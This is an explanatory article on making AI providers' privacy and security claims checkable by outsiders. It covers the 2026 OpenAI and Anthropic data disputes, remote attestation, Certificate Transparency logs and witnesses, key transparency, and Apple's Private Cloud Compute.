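# Verifiable AI systems: replacing privacy and security promises with technical guarantees that outsiders can check

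## What makes a promise checkable

A verifiable AI system is an AI service whose makers let outsiders check what they say about it. Most of these claims are simple, such as that the service keeps no prompts, that the answers come from the model the customer pays for, or that the company ran its safety tests the way it described. Engineers can back such claims with cryptography, security features inside processors, and public records that nobody can edit without being noticed. Much of the industry still relies on privacy policies, contracts and auditors' reports, and a customer who doubts those has little other evidence.

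Two disputes in September 2026 involved that difficulty. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof, found by an unreleased model, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily and had put their drafts into it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI staff replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again, specifically about training, and got no answer.

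OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that its proofs differed significantly from the two mathematicians' work. It added that, while unlikely, it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The two statements can both be true, because the project had run for much longer than two months and the second, stronger statement does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

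To settle the matter, an outsider would need the full list of data that went into the model, a description of how OpenAI strips identities from it, and some reason to think both were complete, all of which OpenAI holds. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* noted that the company's de-identification process is not publicly clear, and removing a name from a draft leaves the mathematics in place. The answer may also depend on account settings. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Comparing the proofs doesn't help much, because a model could have learned something useful from the drafts and still produced a different proof, and two similar proofs could both have drawn on the same published literature.

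Anthropic's dispute was over a rule it had announced openly. In June 2026 it began keeping all prompts and responses from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the step "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and predicted that customers would dislike it. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* first reported customers' objections in September. According to the summary in NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, Nvidia was keeping Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and Palantir wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a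 large US utility dropped a planned test of Fable because Anthropic would not give such a guarantee. The telecoms company C Spire had contracts that barred both labs from training on its data, but it still complained that neither lab would explain clearly what usage data it collected.

These customers knew the rule but had no way to check whether the stored copies were used only for the stated purpose or were actually deleted after 30 days. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic has since begun rolling out an early version of a system in which businesses hold the 30-day records on their own servers. Anthropic says it receives alerts but has no access to the data. The system changes who holds the stored copy but does not by itself change how a prompt is handled while the model is processing it. Kerner (2026) explains in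 *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that during processing, the text normally sits unencrypted in memory that anyone with privileged access to the machine can read.

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang and colleagues brought into AI governance the idea that developers should make claims others can test. Their report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), had nearly sixty authors from universities, companies and research institutes. They argued that the field had plenty of ethical principles but few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. They asked developers to make statements precise enough to be falsifiable, and set out ten mechanisms for producing evidence. Some were institutional, such as third-party audits and bounties for finding bias or safety flaws. Others concerned software, such as audit trails, or hardware, such as secure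 hardware for machine learning. One of their example questions was whether a user could verify the privacy claims of a system for translating sensitive documents. They treated verifiability as a matter of degree, and counted an interview with an auditor as evidence alongside a cryptographic proof.

### Taking a claim apart

Any such claim has five parts, and it can fail at each of them:

- the exact statement;
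- the evidence for it;
- who is able to check that evidence;
- what the checker must still trust;
- what happens when the check fails.

A company can make the promise "We do not keep your prompts" through a privacy policy, an auditor's certificate or an attested system, which is one whose hardware reports which program it is running. The three versions use almost the same words but differ in nearly every other way.

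| | Privacy policy | Auditor's certificate | Attested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | The company deletes prompts, with listed exceptions | The company's controls worked during a past period | The machine about to receive this prompt runs this program |
| Evidence | The company's word, perhaps in a contract | An auditor's opinion, based on samples | A hardware-signed hash of the program, plus its source code |
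| Who can check | Company staff | The auditor | Any client can check the signature; experts can read the code |
| Still trusted | The company | The auditor, and the company's candour with the auditor | The chip maker, the hardware and whoever reviewed the code |
| If the check fails | Perhaps nobody finds out; otherwise a lawsuit | The auditor notes an exception, months later | The client withholds the prompt |

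A promise's exact terms deserve more attention than they usually get. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the conditions. Customers need prior approval, and by default prompts can stay in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. File storage, batch jobs and fine-tuning fall outside the arrangement, so they may store data even for an approved customer. Encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation can stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also withdraw a model from zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from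 the consultancy Convective, points out that the misuse monitoring OpenAI began rolling out in September writes some encrypted exchanges into the customer's own storage, with a 30-day expiry.

A company can store data without training on it, as Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* points out. A customer therefore can't tell from a "no training" clause how long the company will keep the data.

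OpenAI publishes all of this, and it is fairly precise, but a customer can confirm almost none of it from outside. A cache deleted after 24 hours looks the same over the network as one kept for a year. A lawsuit is one way to force the evidence out. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on September 16, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. But litigation is slow, and someone has to suspect a problem before it can start.

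An auditor sees much more of a company's internal workings. Audits commonly take the form of a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an accountancy firm tests samples of a company's controls and gives an opinion on whether they worked over a stated period. The latest one on OpenAI's trust portal covers July 2025 to June 2026, and only customers with an account can read it. OpenAI began training the new model it used for the Navier–Stokes work two months after that period ended, so even a flawless report would leave Buckmaster's question unanswered.

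The service that the Canadian company Cohere launched on September 16 is an example of the attested version. It runs Cohere's models on processors and GPUs that keep the workload's memory encrypted, and a Cohere director told Kerner that every response comes with a report identifying the hardware, software and security policies behind it. Cohere also plans to open-source the whole serving stack so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Until then, customers can check that the machine runs the software Cohere approved, but they have to trust Cohere about whether that software keeps their prompts.

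### The cryptographic parts

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Finding two files with the same hash by brute force would take around $2^{128}$ attempts, which is infeasible. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file without sending it to each other, but they can't judge the file's quality this way.

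To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't show who that holder is, so verification usually relies on a chain of keys, each used to certify the next, that starts from a root of trust the verifier accepts without further proof.

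A commitment fixes data now for disclosure later. The simplest kind is a hash of the data $m$ together with a random number $r$:

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

The maker publishes $c$ and keeps $m$ and $r$ private. To swap $m$ later, the maker would have to find a second input with the same hash. The random number $r$ protects data that outsiders could guess. Without it, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. If OpenAI had published a commitment to its training data before the September dispute, it could have opened the data to an independent auditor, who could have searched for the Codex drafts in a list that had not changed since. The commitment would not have shown that the list was complete, however.

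A trusted execution environment, or TEE, protects data while a computer is processing it. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks access by the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. Cohere's service uses Intel's or AMD's TEE for the main processor and Nvidia's confidential mode for the GPU. Both need protection, since most of a language model's computation runs on the GPU.

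Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. In the textbook illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that feel identical, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red. Cryptographers can do the same for computations, so a company could prove that the model it committed to produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the computation, which has been the main obstacle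 for large models.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation joins hashes, signatures and TEEs into a procedure that a client can run before it hands anything over.

1. **Measure the code.** As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each component before it runs: firmware, operating system, then the serving software and its settings. It folds each hash into a running total, $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$, where $c_i$ is the component it is about to load. Software can add to this total but cannot reset it, so a malicious component cannot erase the trace of its own loading. The final value is the measurement.
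2. **Sign it, with a fresh random value.** The client sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. Without the random number, an operator could record a good report on Monday and replay it on Friday from a machine running something else. The signed report should also contain a public key that the protected program generated for itself. Otherwise an operator could pass along a genuine report from one machine and collect the prompts on another.
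3. **Compare it with an approved value.** The client checks the signature back to the manufacturer's root key, confirms that its own random number is there, and looks up the measurement in a list of approved ones.
4. **Release the data.** If everything matches, the client encrypts its prompt to the public key in the report, and only the measured program can decrypt it. The same step works in the other direction: a model's owner can hold back the key to encrypted weights until the machine has shown that it runs the agreed software. If any check fails, the client sends nothing.

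Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because a measurement is just a long number and somebody has to say which numbers are acceptable. Cohere registers its approved values with a verification service that Intel runs. To know what a value stands for, an outsider needs the source code and a build process that always turns the same source into the same bytes, so that they can compile it and compare hashes. If the operator writes the code, draws up the list of approved values and also supplies the checking software, the client is still relying on the operator's word. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for serving language models confidentially on commercially available hardware, therefore requires that users be able to verify the root of trust independently of the operator.

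What a check proves also depends on when it happens. A start-up check shows that a machine began in an approved state, while a client that sends its own random number learns about the particular machine it is talking to at that moment. Kerner could not establish whether Cohere's machines are verified once, at start-up, or on every request. Updates make verification harder, because somebody has to review and approve the new measurement that every patch produces. The OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali lists updates, incidents and appeals as unsolved problems, but argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone.

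The hardware is the other weakness. Someone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can produce reports that look genuine for a machine that protects nothing, until the manufacturer revokes that key. Physical access to the server makes this kind of attack much easier, and the operator, whom the client wants protection from, has that access.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it behaves as promised. Software that copies every prompt to an outside server still gets a valid measurement, and it passes the check if its hash is on the approved list. So does software with an accidental bug, or a program that fetches new instructions after it is measured. Somebody therefore has to read the code, and for a language model even that is not enough, because much of what the system does depends on weights that nobody can read in the same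 way. Even a perfect report about a server that answers prompts also provides no evidence about a training run elsewhere in the company.

Some technical guarantees prevent a breach, while others only make it detectable. Memory encryption, if it works, prevents an administrator from reading a prompt. With a public log of approved software, the operator can still approve a malicious build, but doing so leaves a permanent entry that others may find. Detection is cheaper than prevention and often covers more breaches, and it deters people who have a reputation to lose. But it requires someone to be looking, and it comes too late to protect privacy, because a customer can't make a leaked business plan secret again. Serious designs tend to use both, with encryption to protect against a curious administrator and a log to protect against the company itself.

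### Four design goals

Systems that aim at verifiability pursue some mix of four goals, and the September disputes touch all of them.

One is to make governance claims and model provenance checkable. When a company says that it ran a certain safety evaluation, or that a model came from certain data, it should point to evidence fixed at the time. Answering Buckmaster's question required such evidence. This may be the hardest of the four, because it requires proof that something did not go into a model.

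The second is attested code, which meets Palantir's demand for something "irrevocable" better than a contract would. A policy is poorly suited to that demand because whoever wrote it can rewrite it. An attested service can also change, but its measurement changes with it, and a client that accepts only the old measurement will refuse to connect.

The third goal is an append-only record of approved software, published models or completed checks, in which anyone can notice a deletion or later edit. These records usually use Merkle trees, which compress a long list into one short hash. They guard in particular against an operator who treats one customer differently. If a client accepts only software listed in the public log, the operator can't give it a special build without listing that build publicly.

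Finally, a gate is a check that must pass before a program starts, a connection opens or an AI agent acts. It may also issue a receipt, a signed record of the check and its result. The client in step four above is a simple gate that fails closed, meaning it sends nothing until the report matches. An outage at the verification service then stops the whole product. An operator under pressure to stay online will be tempted to let requests through unchecked, so it matters a good deal whether the gate runs on the customer's machine or the operator's.

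## Certificate Transparency: a public log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates web browsers rely on. It has run for more than a decade, longer than most other technical methods for checking a company's claims.

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends it a certificate. This is a signed statement by a company, called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to any authority on its built-in list.

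Any authority on that list can vouch for any domain, so one careless authority puts every website at risk. In 2011 that authority was DigiNotar, a Dutch firm. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on June 17, reached the machines that sign certificates on July 1, and issued the first fake certificate on July 10. One of the fakes covered every Google subdomain, and someone used it to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

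DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19, revoked the fake certificates it knew about and told nobody. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), it admitted the breach only after someone in Iran got a certificate warning while trying to log in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum.

The investigators found 531 fake certificates but could not say whether there were more, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records and had tampered with those records. The signing software may also have let the intruder give a fake certificate the serial number and dates of a genuine one, so nobody could trust any certificate from the affected systems. Browsers had relied on DigiNotar to know what it had signed, but by August it no longer did. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* records that the company went bankrupt.

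Two years later, Google engineers proposed a solution in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification better known as RFC 6962. Authorities would submit their certificates to logs that anyone can read, and browsers would reject any certificate without evidence of logging. An intruder could still sign a fake Google certificate, but browsers would reject it unless a log had accepted it for publication. Once it is published, Google can find it and have it revoked.

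Keeping the record outside the certificate authority would not help much if the log's operator could quietly edit it. Laurie and colleagues therefore designed the logs so that readers don't have to trust the operator.

### A tree of eight certificates

The design uses a Merkle tree. Take a log with eight certificates, $d_0$ to $d_7$. The operator first hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one value remains:

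$$h_i = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, d_i), \qquad h_{01} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, h_0 \,\|\, h_1)$$

The leading byte differs for certificates and pairs so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate. The full tree looks like this, with $R_8$ as its root:

```
                     R8
              /              \
         h0123                h4567
        /     \              /     \
     h01       h23        h45       h67
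    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Suppose a reader has the root $R_8$ and wants to know whether certificate $d_5$ is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The reader then climbs from the certificate to the root:

1. Hash $d_5$ to get $h_5$.
2. Combine it with $h_4$ to get $h_{45}$.
3. Combine that with $h_{67}$ to get $h_{4567}$.
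4. Combine that with $h_{0123}$ and compare the result with $R_8$.

If the two match, $d_5$ is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and forging one for a certificate that isn't in the log would require breaking the hash function.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log held four certificates. That root, $R_4$, is the same value as $h_{0123}$ in the larger tree. The operator sends a single hash, $h_{4567}$, and the reader checks that

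$$H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, R_4 \,\|\, h_{4567}) = R_8$$

If the operator had altered or dropped one of the first four certificates, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value of $h_{4567}$ would make the equation hold. The proof is this short because four is a power of two. Going from three certificates to seven takes four hashes, and a consistency proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes.

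Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A billion is slightly less than $2^{30}$, so proving that one certificate is among a billion takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A phone can check the proof instantly without downloading the log.

The operator regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. Anyone who keeps an old tree head can demand a consistency proof between it and the latest one. If the operator has since rewritten an entry covered by the old tree head, it can't produce the proof, and it can't deny having signed the old tree head.

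### What the browser checks

Browsers accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate, because asking for an inclusion proof would slow down the connection. An authority first sends the log a precertificate, a near-final version of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is its promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamp into the finished certificate, and the browser checks the log's signature on it when connecting to the site. A fake certificate can therefore work for up to a day before it appears in public.

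Browsers ask for timestamps from more than one log, which makes a false promise by any one log less useful. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome refuses to connect normally if a publicly trusted certificate doesn't meet these requirements.

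Chrome rejects certificates without a timestamp, but a copy of Chrome stops enforcing this rule if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days. Otherwise, an old browser would start rejecting honest websites whose certificates came with timestamps from logs missing from its list. Google chose to keep those sites reachable, even though this weakens protection for people who don't update.

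Log monitors do the slower checking. A monitor downloads every new entry, rebuilds the tree, compares its root with the signed one, and searches the entries for particular domains. Others test whether log operators include certificates by the promised deadline, requesting an inclusion proof once it has passed. Google does much of this monitoring itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that checks logs' availability, inclusion of certificates and consistency in near real time, with engineers who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

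### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing a victim one that contains a fake certificate for Google and showing Google's monitors one that doesn't. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof from either one checks out. This is called a split view, and a reader can't detect it by checking only the tree they were shown.

Readers can expose a log that shows them different versions by comparing the signed tree heads they received. Two heads that no consistency proof can reconcile are conclusive evidence against the operator. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers, monitors and others to "gossip" about the heads they had seen, but left the method to a later document. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the gossip, and a browser that checks only timestamps has no tree head to share. For web certificates, the practical protection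 comes from Chrome's requirement for two operators and Google's own checks.

Newer logs use witnesses, which are independent parties that sign a log's latest head only after checking a consistency proof from the last head they signed for that log. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness has to store just one head per log and check a short proof, so running one takes very little storage or computation. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add a log with witnesses to a small service that looks up people's encryption keys.

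The number of signatures matters. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, users accept a head with $k$ signatures and monitors require $m$. Users and monitors are sure to have a witness in common only if

$$k + m > n$$

If users accept signatures from three of ten witnesses, monitors need eight to guarantee that the two groups share a witness. If monitors also accepted three, the operator could show one history to three witnesses and a different one to three others, even if every witness was honest. When the groups do overlap, the shared witness still has to be honest. Valsorda's service requires two signatures out of three, so the two groups may have only one witness in common, and if that witness colludes with the operator, users and monitors can be shown different histories.

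A witness doesn't examine the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness can confirm that nobody removed an entry but can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. The page also reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices. One team at Google is responsible for all of them, so the group is less diverse than it sounds, and Transparency.dev itself wants more independent operators.

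Parts of the network are also still experimental. One of the three witnesses Valsorda chose is on Google's list of development witnesses, which Google tells people not to rely on "for any reason".

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025 it emerged that a certificate authority had been issuing certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from the network services company Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs a public directory service at that address, which millions of devices use to translate domain names into numerical addresses. Anyone who holds a working certificate for 1.1.1.1 and can intercept the traffic can pose as Cloudflare and see which sites those devices are looking up.

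Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina had put them in public logs, where the first appeared on February 18, 2024. The first public report came more than 18 months later, on September 1, 2025, when somebody posted about a certificate on the forum Hacker News. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's official security reporting channel, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare began to investigate on September 3, after Zhang posted *Incident Report* (2025) to a public mailing list, saying that three of the certificates were still valid.

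Fina said the certificates were internal tests and that somebody had typed in the wrong address. The record is consistent with this. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the story broke, five within about half an hour, and the certificates also listed made-up domains such as test11.hr. Fina also said it had kept the private keys to itself and destroyed them, but Cloudflare noted that it could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it could not have seen someone intercepting traffic close to a user.

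Cloudflare was about as well placed as anyone to catch this, since it runs its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these. The monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare has so many names and certificates that staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it had left alerts off for some of its own domains.

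The company said it would fix all three and change how staff sort incoming security reports. It also started building a page for exploring logged certificates, and promised to add certificates for IP addresses.

The logs worked in this case, since the evidence was complete, public and impossible to delete. But only someone who knows which certificates the owner requested can tell that a log entry is suspicious, and here that was Cloudflare. More monitors run by strangers would have helped only if one of them happened to recognise the address, which is roughly how the certificates were found.

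The detection also involved some luck. Chrome, Firefox, and Apple's and Android's software don't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's does. Most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be logged, so these certificates could have worked there without appearing in a log. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" for that reason, and is working to bring the logging requirement to such programs.

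### Log formats and browser rules in 2026

Since June 15, 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required the authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate. Previously, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking a Chrome rule, although Chrome would reject the certificate. The new requirement also helps people whose software never checks for timestamps. It would not have applied to Fina, which is not on Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

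Publishing certificates can also reveal information that customers want to keep private, such as the name of an unannounced product or an internal server. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, let customers opt out of logging until June. It now advises those who want to keep names out of public logs to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

The logs have changed more than the rules. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Its older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run. Each log kept its certificates in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, which monitors could overload by trying to read everything. Operators then had to slow the monitors down, which delayed the discovery of bad certificates. Several important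 logs also missed their 24-hour deadlines.

The newer format, which Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or certificates. Any web server or storage service can serve them, and because they never change, caches close to the readers can keep copies. A log in this format normally adds the certificate to the tree before it returns the timestamp, instead of promising to add it later.

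Chrome began accepting logs of this kind in March 2025, with a maximum delay of one minute (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). At first each certificate still needed a timestamp from at least one old-style log, in case the new software failed or monitors couldn't yet read the new format. By November, approved logs from three operators used that format, and *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the requirement. Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs on February 28, 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only tiled ones. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) officially replaced the 2013 specification but has had less influence than the tiled format. Google Chrome still tests logs against either the 2013 version or the tiled format.

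Old logs eventually close, so records that can't be altered can still become hard to obtain. In June 2026, when DigiCert was about to shut down several logs from 2024 and 2025, Valsorda complained that they were too slow to copy between the announcement and the shutdown. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, agreed to keep the logs for the second half of 2025 open longer and to allow faster downloads, but went ahead with closing the others.

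A larger change is due in 2027. Signatures that resist attack by quantum computers are much bigger than today's, and a certificate now arrives with several, including those in the chain of authorities and one for each log timestamp. Google (2026) announced in February that Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with the larger signatures. Google and its partners are developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace most of the signatures with a compact proof from a tree. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* reports that Google planned to test the design for the rest of 2026 and start the new system in 2027. The browser would then check that a certificate is in a log, whereas today it accepts a log's promise to add it.

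### Logs of people's keys

Encrypted messaging has the same weakness that DigiNotar exposed. When Joe writes to Alice on WhatsApp, his phone asks WhatsApp's server for Alice's public key and encrypts the message to it. If the server instead sends a key whose private half an eavesdropper holds, the eavesdropper can read the message even though the encryption works correctly. Users can rule this out by comparing codes on each other's screens, but that is inconvenient, especially in large groups.

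Key transparency puts the directory of keys in a Merkle tree, so Alice's phone and Joe's phone can check that they have the same entry for Alice. The operator could still add a false key, but it would also be visible to Alice's own app. If the operator shows Alice and Joe different versions of the directory, it has to keep the two versions separate permanently. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) calls this a forked view and describes it as easy to detect.

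Certificate logs would be a poor model for key transparency to copy directly, because a list of everyone's phone numbers and keys can't be public and a phone can't download billions of entries to look for its owner's. An inclusion proof also shows only that a key is in the log, but Joe needs to know that it is Alice's current key. Valsorda describes key transparency as considerably more complex than ordinary logs, but with better privacy and, in some settings, better scaling.

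His own small service deals with the privacy problem by replacing each email address with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone given the result can check. An ordinary hash would let outsiders test guessed addresses against the log.

WhatsApp's directory has had an outside auditor, Cloudflare, since 2024. Meunier and Galicer explain how the audit works in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. WhatsApp gathers new and changed keys into a batch and produces a new version of the tree, which it calls an epoch. It sends Cloudflare the epoch's number, the previous root and the new one. As a witness, Cloudflare confirms that the number follows the last one and that it has never seen a different root for that number, then signs the result and the time. In a separate step that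 takes more computation, it recomputes the change from the old tree to the new one to confirm that WhatsApp made only permitted changes. Anyone can download the proofs and repeat this check.

Cloudflare sees only hashes, not names, phone numbers or keys, so it can't tell whether a new key for Alice came from Alice, who may have lost her phone, or from an impostor. Only Alice or her devices can know that. The audit shows that WhatsApp keeps one directory and changes it by the rules, but not that every key in it is correct.

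WhatsApp is meant to publish an epoch every 30 seconds. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes an incident in which publication failed and Cloudflare stopped signing. Updates piled up, and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, exceeding the capacity Cloudflare had provisioned. The paper attributes the shortage of auditors to the technology's novelty, its competing designs and the expense of checking such a large directory. With a single auditor, WhatsApp and Cloudflare could collude to present a split view, so users have to trust them not to.

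### Logs of released software

Public logs can also stop a company from secretly sending one customer a special version of a program. The log for the programming language Go is one example. Google runs a service from which most Go developers download code packages, and it logs the name, version and hash of each package version the service handles. The standard download tool requires an inclusion proof before it accepts a package. Package authors don't need to manage keys, and they can use third-party services that email them when a new version appears under their name. Google also logs software for Android, the LVFS project logs firmware updates for computers, and Sigstore logs software signatures. Apple has applied the idea to AI with a public log of the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers.

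Software logs take more work to check than certificate logs. Cloudflare could have recognised an unauthorised certificate for 1.1.1.1 at a glance, because the certificate contains the address. An entry in a software log may contain only a name, a version number and a hash, so a malicious version can look exactly like a routine update. To judge it, somebody needs a copy of the software, the skill to analyse it, and a reason to spend the time.

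## Apple Private Cloud Compute: phones that refuse unverified servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in June 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before a phone sends a prompt, it checks which software the server is running, and it sends nothing if that software is missing from Apple's log of server software.

Many everyday requests go to PCC. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofread and rewrote text on its own but used PCC to summarise an email, suggest a reply or turn a paragraph into a table. The system chooses between the two without telling the user, and it has no setting that keeps everything on the device.

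### Why end-to-end encryption doesn't work here

When someone sends an iMessage, their device encrypts it so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. Apple's servers relay the message without being able to read it. This works because the servers only need to deliver the message, but a model can't summarise an email without processing its words.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a server process a prompt without decrypting it. The security company Trail of Bits judged it still too slow for large language models at cloud scale in *PCC*, a review published the same week as Apple's announcement. A PCC server therefore has to decrypt the prompt, and the prompt's privacy depends on what can happen to it on that server.

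Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how this goes wrong in ordinary cloud services. A software update may start logging prompts by accident, and nobody outside can tell. An administrator with remote access may copy private data while trying to fix an outage, and criminals try to steal administrators' passwords for the same access. Apple set five requirements in response:

- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
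- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits back every promise, and none of the promises depends on outside components such as load balancers, which distribute requests among servers.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's own engineers have no way around the protections, even in an emergency.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen person without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
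- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

### One request from start to finish

Apple's description and the token exchange that Dittmar and colleagues reconstructed give the following sequence.

1. **Get anonymous credentials.** The phone proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC, and receives a long-lived token. It then exchanges this token, through a relay, for a batch of single-use ones.
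2. **Ask for servers.** A load balancer returns a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs but not who is asking.
3. **Check the servers.** The phone checks each server's certificate and the signed report of its software, then looks for the software's measurement in the public log. It drops any server that fails.
4. **Encrypt the prompt.** The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. Load balancers and gateways don't have the keys.
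5. **Send it through the relay.** Another company runs the relay, which sees the phone's internet address but can't read the prompt. Apple's systems receive the request without that address. A gateway checks the single-use token and forwards the request.
6. **Answer and delete.** The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The tokens in step 1 rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In outline, Apple has an RSA public key $(N, e)$ and a private exponent $d$. The phone invents a token $t$, picks a random number $r$ and sends

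$$x = H(t)\, r^e \bmod N$$

Apple signs this value and returns

$$x^d = H(t)^d\, r \bmod N$$

The phone divides by $r$ to get $H(t)^d$, an ordinary signature on $t$. When the phone later redeems the token, Apple can confirm that it signed the token but can't tell for which device, because $r$ is random and $x$ is therefore equally consistent with every possible token.

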